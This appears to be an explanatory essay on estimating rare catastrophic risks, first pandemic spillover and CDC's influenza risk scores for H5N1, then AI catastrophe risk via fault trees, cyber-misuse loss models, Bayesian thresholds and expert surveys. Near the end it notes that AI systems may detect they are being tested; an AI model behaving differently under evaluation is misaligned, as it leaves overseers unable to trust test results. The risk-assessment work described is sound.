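A pandemic virus first has to circulate among animals that live near people. Clearing a forest can push bats and rodents to feed around farms and houses, and a shed that holds thousands of chickens or pigs lets a virus multiply quickly. The virus then has to infect a person, which virologists call spillover. Hunting, the wildlife trade, live-animal markets and unprotected farm work all make spillover more frequent. Most spillovers do not lead to a pandemic, because the virus spreads poorly from person to person and usually needs genetic changes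 to spread better. An influenza virus can acquire these changes through mutation or through reassortment, in which two influenza viruses infect the same cell and exchange genes. Once a virus spreads easily among people, how far it spreads depends on crowding, travel and how many people are already immune.

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, a spillover leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infections, counting the first. That is two infections if R is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. A virus that gets slightly better at spreading therefore gets many more chances to adapt, even while it still cannot cause a pandemic.

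The yearly rate of new pandemics from a given virus is the number of spillovers per year multiplied by q, the chance that a spillover leads to sustained spread. Health agencies can roughly count spillovers, but q is almost unknown. For H5N1, a bird influenza virus, ASPR TRACIE's *Avian Influenza Quick Facts* (2026) reports 1,000 human cases and 479 deaths since 2003. None of these cases started a pandemic, so by the rule of three q is probably below 0.3% per reported case. If q were 0.3%, the 76 cases reported in the United States since 2024 would have carried about a one-in-five chance of a pandemic. q may be far lower, but the virus keeps changing, so past cases are an imperfect guide.

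### Ten scores for one virus

In 2010 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to develop the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), which compares animal influenza viruses that do not yet circulate in people. It scores each virus on emergence, the risk that it will become able to spread from person to person in a sustained way, and on impact, the harm it would do to public health if it did. An H3N2 virus found in Indiana in 2011 scored about as high on emergence as the most worrying bird virus of 2017, but much lower on impact.

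Government experts on human and animal health score a virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, each expert covering only a few. CDC averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a fixed weight and adds up the results. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) gives these figures for an H5N1 virus from a person infected in Texas during the outbreak in dairy cattle:

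| Element | Score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 4.75 | 0.293 | 0.143 |
| Transmission between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.193 | 0.034 |
| Binding to human-type receptors | 3.00 | 0.143 | 0.065 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 9.14 | 0.110 | 0.193 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Genetic signs of adaptation | 6.50 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
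| Poor match with existing vaccines | 4.71 | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.021 | 0.293 |
| Lack of antiviral treatment | 3.40 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

The weights come from a ranking. A panel of influenza experts put the ten elements in order of importance for each question, and the weights match a standard formula that uses only the rank k:

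weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/10)/10.

The top-ranked element always gets a weight of 0.293 and the bottom-ranked one 0.010. The weights therefore reflect only the panel's judgement about the order. They are not based on how often each element preceded a pandemic, because there have been too few influenza pandemics to work that out.

Adding weighted scores can also overstate the risk from a virus that attaches poorly to cells in the human nose and throat. Such a virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic, however widespread it is in birds, but its high scores elsewhere partly make up for the low one. Understating risk may be a more serious problem. If the Texas virus changed so much that it earned a 10 for both receptor binding and transmission between laboratory animals, its emergence score would rise from 5.79 to only 7.37, which CDC still classes as moderate (4.0 to 7.9). The experts would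 probably raise other scores too, and CDC publishes the numbers as well as the category, but a government that waited for a "high" rating before acting might respond too late.

CDC can use the tool even when data are missing. In April 2013, soon after China reported the first human infections with a bird virus called H7N9, nobody yet knew whether it spread between laboratory animals. CDC tried the lowest possible score for that element, a moderate one and the highest, and got emergence scores of 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. Decision-makers saw immediately how much the score could vary and which experiment would narrow the range. When the experimental results arrived a month later, the score was 6.4.

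CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Questions & Answers* calls the tool evaluative rather than predictive, because "Flu is unpredictable, as are future pandemics." The scores are not probabilities (an emergence score of 5.79 does not mean a 58% chance) and refer to no period of time, so nobody can test their calibration. Researchers could test whether high-scoring viruses cause pandemics more often than low-scoring ones, but not yet, because none of the scored viruses has caused a pandemic.

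### The H5N1 scores since 2023

CDC has scored the pandemic risk of several viruses from the branch of H5N1 now circulating in American animals. CIDRAP's *CDC raises risk slightly for recent H5N1 avian flu viruses* covers one from a Spanish mink farm, and CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* covers the two scored in 2025.

| Virus | Scored in | Emergence | Impact |
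|---|---|---|---|
| Mink, Spain | April 2023 | 5.13 | 6.24 |
| Human case, Texas | June 2024 | 5.79 | 6.12 |
| Human case, California | March 2025 | 5.59 | 5.91 |
| Human case, Washington | March 2025 | 5.21 | 6.00 |

Experiments on ferrets may explain most of the rise in the emergence score in 2024. Earlier viruses of this branch had not spread significantly through the air between laboratory animals, but the Texas virus infected four of six ferrets that way. If the score for transmission between laboratory animals rose from 3.9, the top of the low range, to 7.00, that alone would add 0.60 to the emergence score, which rose by 0.66 in total. The virus still bound mainly to bird-type receptors, which kept the emergence score down.

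The small fall in 2025 means little because the ranges of scores that the experts considered acceptable overlapped, and all the viruses stayed in the moderate category. CDC does not appear to have published new IRAT scores for H5N1 in 2026. Jones and Beitelshees (2026), in *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)*, used a different tool that assesses eleven traits and gave the virus 3.28 out of 5, or "moderate-high". The scales differ, so this isn't evidence that the risk has gone up.

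There was plenty of new information to score. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces a European count of 76 American cases from April 2024 to late November 2026. Five of them were in Washington and Oregon that October and November, and one of those five patients died. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) kept its rating of the current risk to the public at "low", having found no spread between people in the United States. CDC rates the risk as moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals. A low rating for the public today is compatible with a moderate score for the virus's potential to cause a pandemic later. A newspaper could truthfully report the risk from bird flu as low, moderate, or moderate to high, depending on which rating it used.

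A joint assessment by three international agencies (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026) also rated the global risk as low, since H5N1 would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently through the air between people. The virologist Angela Rasmussen was more worried by the end of the year. In *Bird Flu Pandemic Risk Dumpster Fire* (2026), she agreed that H5N1 is not a pandemic virus now but argued that every human infection gives it another chance to adapt. Her concern about how fast the virus gets these chances is compatible with the agencies' low rating, which describes the virus as it is now.

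An assessment can track that change only if testing continues. The CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) cites a survey that found antibodies to the virus in 7% of the dairy workers tested in Michigan and Colorado, so official counts miss many infections. The Los Angeles Times' *What's the prognosis for bird flu in 2026?* (2026) reports that cuts to funding and staff have since reduced federal surveillance. A drop in reported cases could now result from fewer infections or from less testing.

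CDC also lists signs that would change its assessment, including spread beyond a household, more cases with no link to animals, and sustained spread among pigs. These are sensible indicators, but most lack thresholds. For example, CDC doesn't specify how many cases would count as "large or sudden increases," or what the government would do in response. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) comes closer to a preset plan by pairing scenarios with recommended actions.

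### Which vaccine to make

CDC built the tool partly to help choose which viruses to develop vaccines against. Ranking the viruses is enough for that choice, even if nobody knows the yearly probability of a pandemic. Manufacturers need months to produce a new influenza vaccine, so governments prepare vaccine strains in advance and stockpile some finished vaccine.

In 2014 American officials used a shortened version of the tool to compare ten groups of H5N1 viruses. Judged against the vaccines already in the stockpile, the top three groups scored 5.99, 5.94 and 5.61. The government added a vaccine against the third-ranked group because it also considered production deadlines, existing contracts and the availability of vaccine strains.

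The link between scores and decisions was weaker in the recent outbreak. In July 2024, soon after CDC scored the Texas virus, the US health department gave Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against H5 influenza, and in January 2025 it promised about $590 million more. It cancelled the award in May 2025, less than four weeks after CDC had published two more scores, both moderate. The assessed risk had hardly changed, so it cannot explain the cancellation. Officials cited doubts about mRNA technology.

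### Hotspots and a catalogue of viruses

IRAT assesses known influenza viruses. Other researchers have tried to work out where unknown viruses are most likely to reach people.

*Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Kate Jones and colleagues, 2008) lists 335 occasions between 1940 and 2004 when a new human disease emerged. About 60% of the diseases came from animals, and nearly three quarters of those came from wildlife. To produce an influential map of the risk, the researchers divided the world's land into a grid and related past events to population density, population growth, rainfall and the number of mammal species in each cell. A later version of the map by Toph Allen and colleagues (2017) found the highest risk in tropical forest regions with many mammal species and changing land use.

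Countries with more laboratories discover more diseases, so both teams had to correct for research effort, and their maps depend heavily on that correction. The maps also show only relative risk, so a cell with ten times the average risk may still go a century without producing a new disease. They are more useful for deciding where to build laboratories and train doctors, since the benefits of doing so accumulate over decades.

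The US Agency for International Development (USAID) used this approach in PREDICT, a programme that ran from 2009 to 2020 and cost about $207 million. Its teams worked in some thirty countries, mostly in places where people and wildlife meet. They took swabs and blood from bats, rodents, monkeys and people, and tested them for genetic sequences shared by whole families of viruses, so they could detect viruses nobody had described. They sampled more than 160,000 animals and people and found over 900 new viruses. One, an ebolavirus called Bombali, was found in bats in Sierra Leone and has not yet been found in a sick person. The programme also trained thousands of health workers and laboratory staff.

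PREDICT's leaders then proposed a much larger survey, the Global Virome Project. In 2018 they estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million unknown viruses from the families that matter most, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might be able to infect people. They said that finding around 70% of the total would cost $1.2 billion over ten years. PREDICT had found fewer than one in a thousand of the estimated 1.67 million.

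Researchers need a way to rank the viruses on a list this long. Zoë Grange and colleagues (2021) scored 887 wildlife viruses on 31 risk factors, and the top twelve were all already known to infect people. This is only weak evidence that the ranking works, because several of the factors depend on what a virus has already done in people. The ranking also put some newly discovered coronaviruses above viruses known to have infected people, and later events could show whether that was correct.

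USAID let PREDICT's main funding run out in 2019, then briefly extended the program when Covid-19 arrived. A $125 million successor called DEEP VZN started in 2021, but USAID ended it ahead of schedule in 2023. Critics had warned that field workers could infect themselves while collecting dangerous viruses, and that a published list of the most dangerous ones could help someone start a pandemic deliberately. Collecting viruses could therefore add to the risk it is meant to measure, unlike monitoring an earthquake fault, which doesn't make an earthquake more likely.

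### Should we watch animals or people?

The best-known case against the catalogue of animal viruses is *Pandemics*, by Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018). They argued that scientists have seen too few viruses jump to humans, and understand the causes of those jumps too poorly, to pick out the next one from a list. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* quotes their view that broad surveys will advance the study of virus evolution but have "little practical value" for understanding and limiting outbreaks. They would spend the money on monitoring people in real time, with sequencing machines and trained staff in the poorer regions where outbreaks may be more likely. They would also combine genetic, clinical and contact data within days of detecting an outbreak.

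Critics of cataloguing viruses argue that the catalogue would rarely change what anyone does. A health ministry cannot make vaccines against 500,000 viruses that might infect people, but it can isolate patients the same day it learns of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia.

The American H5N1 cases mostly support the argument for surveillance of people. An adult in Missouri and a child in California were infected without known contact with infected animals (Shimabukuro, 2024), and ordinary influenza surveillance found both cases. According to the CDC, some farm workers tested positive before any animal on their farm did. In November 2025, a Washington State resident became the first person known to have caught a related virus, H5N5, which surveillance of wild birds had not previously detected in the region. But surveillance of people can detect a virus only after it has spread to them from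 animals, and it works best when doctors know what to test for. Doctors could test for H5 because decades of work on animal influenza had produced the tests.

Aaron Bernstein and colleagues defend earlier action in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (2022), arguing that waiting for people to fall ill costs more. They favour less deforestation, better control of the wildlife trade, and closer surveillance of spillover, including shared databases of viruses. They estimate that these measures would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year, on average, to new viruses from animals. Much of that average comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

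Andrew Dobson and colleagues (2020) had estimated that a similar package would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year, or about $18 billion to $27 billion after subtracting the climate benefit of protecting forests. By far the largest item was ending the farming of wild animals for meat in China. They estimated the damage from Covid-19 at $8 trillion to $16 trillion.

Whether prevention is worth this price depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $80 billion to $160 billion a year, and the package would have to cut the risk by 11% to 34% to pay for itself. That seems possible, but nobody has measured the reduction. If the yearly chance were 0.3%, the package would have to cut the risk by 37% on the most favourable figures. On the least favourable, it could not pay for itself through pandemic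 prevention alone.

The evidence that spillover can be reduced is better for particular viruses than for pandemics in general. Hongjie Yu and colleagues estimated that human infections with H7N9 fell by 97% to 99% in the four Chinese cities they studied after live-poultry markets closed in 2013. China began vaccinating poultry against the virus nationwide in 2017, and ASPR TRACIE lists no human case since March 2019. With H7N9, officials knew which virus they were fighting and where people caught it. Protecting forests to prevent spillover of unidentified viruses is more speculative, but it does not require a catalogue of viruses. A government can therefore accept Holmes and colleagues' criticism of the catalogue and still fund forest protection.

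### The pandemic that came from pigs

In 2009 an H1N1 influenza virus from pigs emerged in Mexico and caused a pandemic. Governments had spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic, but most expected H5N1 from birds in Asia. Many experts had also assumed that a pandemic would need a type of influenza new to humans, but H1N1 viruses already circulated every winter.

Gavin Smith and colleagues (2009) reconstructed the family tree of the 2009 swine flu virus and found that it had split from its closest known relatives in pigs about a decade or more earlier. Nobody had sampled its lineage in that time, and the virus had probably spread among people for several months before anyone noticed. Better surveillance of pigs might have found its ancestors, though researchers would still have had to recognise them as more dangerous than other pig viruses.

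Surveillance of people detected the virus, but late. When laboratories identified it in two children in southern California in April 2009, it had already spread widely in Mexico. Manufacturers started on a vaccine quickly, but American vaccinations began only in October, a few weeks before the autumn wave peaked. CDC researchers later estimated that the vaccine had prevented about a million cases in the United States, compared with some 60 million that occurred. Detecting the virus two months earlier would probably not have stopped the pandemic, but the vaccine could have arrived before most of the autumn infections.

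### What had been flagged before Covid-19

The warnings before Covid-19 were more accurate. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, virologists warned repeatedly that related coronaviruses in bats could infect people. A 2007 review called the combination of these bat viruses and the trade in exotic mammals in southern China a time bomb. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases included SARS, the related disease MERS, and "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease not yet known. Nobody had predicted when the next coronavirus pandemic would begin, and no published catalogue contained SARS-CoV-2, the virus that caused it. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus reached people through natural contact with animals or a laboratory accident.

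The general warning was useful even though it did not identify the specific virus. Vaccine designers already knew from research on SARS and MERS which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence within days of the SARS-CoV-2 genome's release in January 2020. This favours studying a few dangerous virus families in depth over listing hundreds of thousands of individual viruses.

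Faster detection in people could also have helped. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues (2021) estimated that the first infection occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019, but doctors in Wuhan did not recognise the cluster of unusual pneumonia until late December. Detecting the outbreak in November would have been hard, because only a few people were ill and pneumonia is common in winter. Routine sequencing of samples from severe cases might have revealed it a few weeks earlier than doctors did.

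When cases grow exponentially, acting a few weeks earlier can greatly reduce their number. If cases double every d days, acting t days earlier divides their number by about 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of five days, acting one week earlier cuts cases by about 62%, two weeks by 86% and three weeks by 95%. Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same figures (66%, 86% and 95%) from a detailed model of what would have happened if China had imposed its restrictions one, two or three weeks earlier.

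The model assumes that authorities act as soon as they have the information. Other countries had clear evidence of danger from late January, when Chinese officials confirmed that the virus spread between people and then closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. But many governments in Europe and North America took few strong measures until March.

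## How is the risk of an AI catastrophe estimated when none has happened?

When the US government set out in the early 1970s to estimate how often a large American power reactor would melt down, none had yet done so. American power reactors had run for a combined total of only about 200 years. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would have a meltdown in most years.

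The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, produced a more useful estimate by breaking a meltdown into smaller failures. Engineers had often seen pumps fail to start and valves stick. They could calculate the probability of a meltdown from how often each part failed and which combinations of failures would melt the core. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two techniques for this kind of calculation. Researchers who try to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe now borrow from both.

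### How to calculate a meltdown

A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps when the electricity grid fails, and each has a 1% chance of not starting. The reactor loses all power only if both fail. Engineers draw this as an AND gate and, if the two failures are independent, multiply their probabilities to get 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If either of two faults could stop a generator from starting, such as a flat starter battery or a blocked fuel line, they draw an OR gate. When the faults are independent and have probabilities a and b, the probability of at least one occurring is a + b − ab.

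An event tree starts from a first mishap and works forward. Suppose the grid fails once every ten years, both generators fail in 1 in 10,000 of those cases, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of five. The core melts at a rate of

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.000002 a year,

or once in 500,000 years.

That number is unreliable because it assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood also disables both generators in 1 of every 1,000 grid failures, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the meltdown rate rises elevenfold, to once in about 45,000 years. The flood is much rarer than a fault in either generator, but it accounts for ten elevenths of the risk. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

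The 1975 study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound about six times as high. A review panel endorsed the trees in 1978 but was certain the study had understated its uncertainty. The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have melted down, in three accidents. If the central estimate had applied to all of them, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%. The estimate was therefore probably too low, although the study examined only two American reactors, and Chernobyl's had a very different design. Even so, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the later record. In 1975, counting meltdowns could not have distinguished a rate of one per 100 reactor-years from one per million.

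### Accidents that almost happened

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

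Engineers call an event like the one at Davis-Besse a precursor. For each precursor, they estimate the probability p that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the time T over which the precursors occurred gives an estimate of the accident rate:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/T.

A hypothetical fleet of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown but has had twenty precursors. Fifteen had a 0.1% chance of ending in a meltdown, four had a 1% chance, and one had a 10% chance. These probabilities add up to 0.155, so the estimated rate is one meltdown in about 6,500 reactor-years. With the same record, the rule of three would show only that the rate is probably below one in 330 reactor-years.

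The worst precursor accounts for nearly two thirds of that estimate, and its 10% figure comes from an event tree, so precursor analysis still depends on event trees. When the US nuclear regulator first applied the method to the 1970s, it estimated a few severe accidents per thousand reactor-years, dozens of times the 1975 estimate. Industry reviewers thought this rate was far too high.

Precursors can be more useful for finding a particular weakness. Early in 1978 an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors recommended telling operators not to cut off the emergency cooling in such a case. A year later, the operators at Three Mile Island had not received this advice.

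### Combinations that nobody listed

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on Three Mile Island to argue that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would necessarily help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. If he was right, fault trees leave out the combinations of failures that matter most.

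Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it seems, because much the same combination of failures had occurred at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. The 1975 study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that most worried regulators. Defenders of the trees add that analysts don't need to list every way of losing cooling water if they can group them by effect and estimate how often each group occurs. Researchers at Berkeley raised a different objection after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled. They found that constant training and open reporting of mistakes kept serious accidents very rare.

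These replies answer only part of Perrow's objection. Engineers could list the stuck valve after seeing it once, but after some catastrophes nobody would be able to correct the list. A tree also counts only the scenarios its makers thought of, so its total is likely to be too low unless they were pessimistic elsewhere. Trees are better for comparing safety measures than for estimating total risk. If the flood accounts for ten elevenths of the known risk, moving the generators uphill is a good idea even if some unlisted scenario doubles the total.

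### A report card for an AI system

Listing scenarios is much harder for AI than for a reactor, which has a fixed set of parts and a well-known worst outcome. A general-purpose AI system might write software and answer questions about viruses, and people keep finding new uses for it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore organises the search for hazards around "aspects" of the system. These are its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as send email or run code), and the areas of life in which it could cause harm.

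Assessors ask how each aspect could lead to harm, both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. An AI system that manages a hospital's computers could help an intruder if it is skilled at finding security holes, and could delete patients' records if it is careless. The assessors also ask how aspects interact. They then trace each pathway forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the features that would make it possible. They grade what they find on standard scales and record their assumptions in a workbook.

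The assessors therefore work from whatever they know about the system and produce a report card that gives risk levels in bands. This procedure may reveal hazards that would not appear on a list of familiar attacks, which partly answers Perrow. But bands are harder to test than probabilities, and two teams might put the same system in different bands. Having several teams assess one system independently would show how serious this problem is.

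### From a test score to a yearly loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly loss from specific crimes. For each crime, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attacker has to get through a series of steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one.

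Suppose ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year to hold a company's data to ransom, which is 40 attempts in all:

| Step | Success rate | Attempts that get past it each year | The same with AI help at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reach the important machines | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Lock the data before anyone notices | 0.2, or 0.4 with AI | 0.8 | 1.6 |

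Without AI, the attackers succeed 0.8 times a year on average. If AI raises the last success rate from 0.2 to 0.4, they succeed 1.6 times a year. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year then rises from 55% to 80%. These figures don't predict when an attack will succeed.

The table also shows where AI could help attackers most. Perfect success at entering the network would double the number of successful attacks, while perfect success at the last step would multiply it by five. Small improvements at every step can matter as much as a large improvement at one. If AI raised all four rates by a fifth, the total would also roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Defenders could halve the number of successful attacks by halving any one of the rates.

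Murray and colleagues built nine such models of attacks ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the rates without AI from case studies and crime statistics. Much of this data dates from before criminals used AI widely. They chose cybercrime partly because AI is already increasing the risk there and the losses are comparatively easy to measure, according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

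Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, link the estimate to AI. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts what each rate would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. For every answer, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, using a single expert's answers for each draw, to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

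Gathering expert estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make as many as 50 estimates in each of two rounds for a single risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

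In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher if attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than if they used none. The largest increase was in the model of fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. Expected losses rose further if the AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI raised losses mainly by increasing the number of attacks in some models, and by making attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

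The eight models without human estimates may understate the increase. In the ransomware model, which had both kinds of estimate, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts were not always consistent. One gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the value without it, apparently after overlooking the starting figure.

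In two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best current AI lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts explained that the tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of how the calculation turns ranges into averages. For quantities such as the damage from an attack, the average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6.

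With a best guess of $10 million and a range from 0 to $100 million, the average is about $23 million. If an estimator keeps that best guess but narrows the range to $5–15 million, the average falls to $10 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original ones, so the expected loss could fall even where they thought AI would make no difference.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models assume that attackers get round all the AI companies' safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Publishing the numbers is still useful because critics can dispute a particular success rate.

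### When should a government act on the estimate?

A government that knows the expected loss must still decide how much risk is too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want limits expressed as a probability of harm, whereas most AI companies' policies consider only whether a system has a dangerous capability. They propose to estimate that probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on combining many kinds of evidence around a limit.

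Suppose a government will restrict any AI system that has more than a 15% chance of causing over $1 billion of losses from fraudulent emails in a year. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new system can write such emails as well as an expert. If it can, the chance of passing the loss limit is 30%, and if it cannot, the chance is 5%. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%,

so the government does nothing. The analysts then run a test that 90% of systems with the skill pass, along with 20% of those without it. The new system passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has the skill rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 53%, and the chance of passing the loss limit rises to 18%. The government should now act. If email companies then introduce a filter that halves the 30% figure, the chance of passing the limit falls back to 10%, although the AI system is as capable as before.

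Real inputs would include test results, reports of attacks and expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 20% could count as 2 successes in 10 attempts. If investigators later observe 8 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 10 in 30, or 33%. The expert's opinion matters less as real cases accumulate.

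Large networks need many estimates. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues use fraudulent emails as a case study and do not propose a definitive limit.

### What 272 experts think

A simpler approach is to ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can change their own answers.

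The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each kind they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations "continue their existing practices", and once on the assumption of "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

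| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic efforts, every risk still had at least a 5% chance.

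These numbers depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it costs $200 billion a year and AI is responsible for a tenth of that, AI's share would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting mass deaths.

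Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The stricter definition explains some of the gap, and the choice of participants may explain more of it. Specialists in a danger tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The participants in this study were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the risks in their own field. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% took part.

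The percentages also cannot be combined into one, because the categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either of the first two) and one event could cause several of the harms. This rules out, for example, treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent, which would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. The study is better evidence about which risks specialists consider most serious than about the yearly probability of any of them.

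### How could anyone check these estimates?

An insurer can test a model of flood risk against a century of flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that AI risk models have no comparable test, because the catastrophes have not happened and near-accidents are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims often conceal attacks, sources disagree about the damage, and public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped anyone exploit them. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find out what attackers could have done without it.

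Most models also assume that uncertainty about one step is independent of uncertainty about the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers this unlikely for AI, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose analysts think AI is equally likely to leave each success rate in the ransomware example unchanged or to raise it by half. If the four steps are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four rates rise, which would take the total from 0.8 successful attacks a year to about 4. If the same skill drives all four, that chance is 1 in 2. The average rises far less, from about 2.0 successful attacks a year to 2.4. Modelling such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four quantities to 45 for ten.

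Benchmarks add another source of error because they can show that a capability exists, but are much weaker evidence of how often criminals will use it or succeed with it. AI systems may also detect that they are being tested, and once they solve every task, the score can't distinguish a stronger system from a weaker one. A poor test can change the decision. In the example of the government's limit, if 60% of systems without the skill passed the test instead of 20%, the same result would raise the chance of large losses from 10% to only 12%, and the government would not act.

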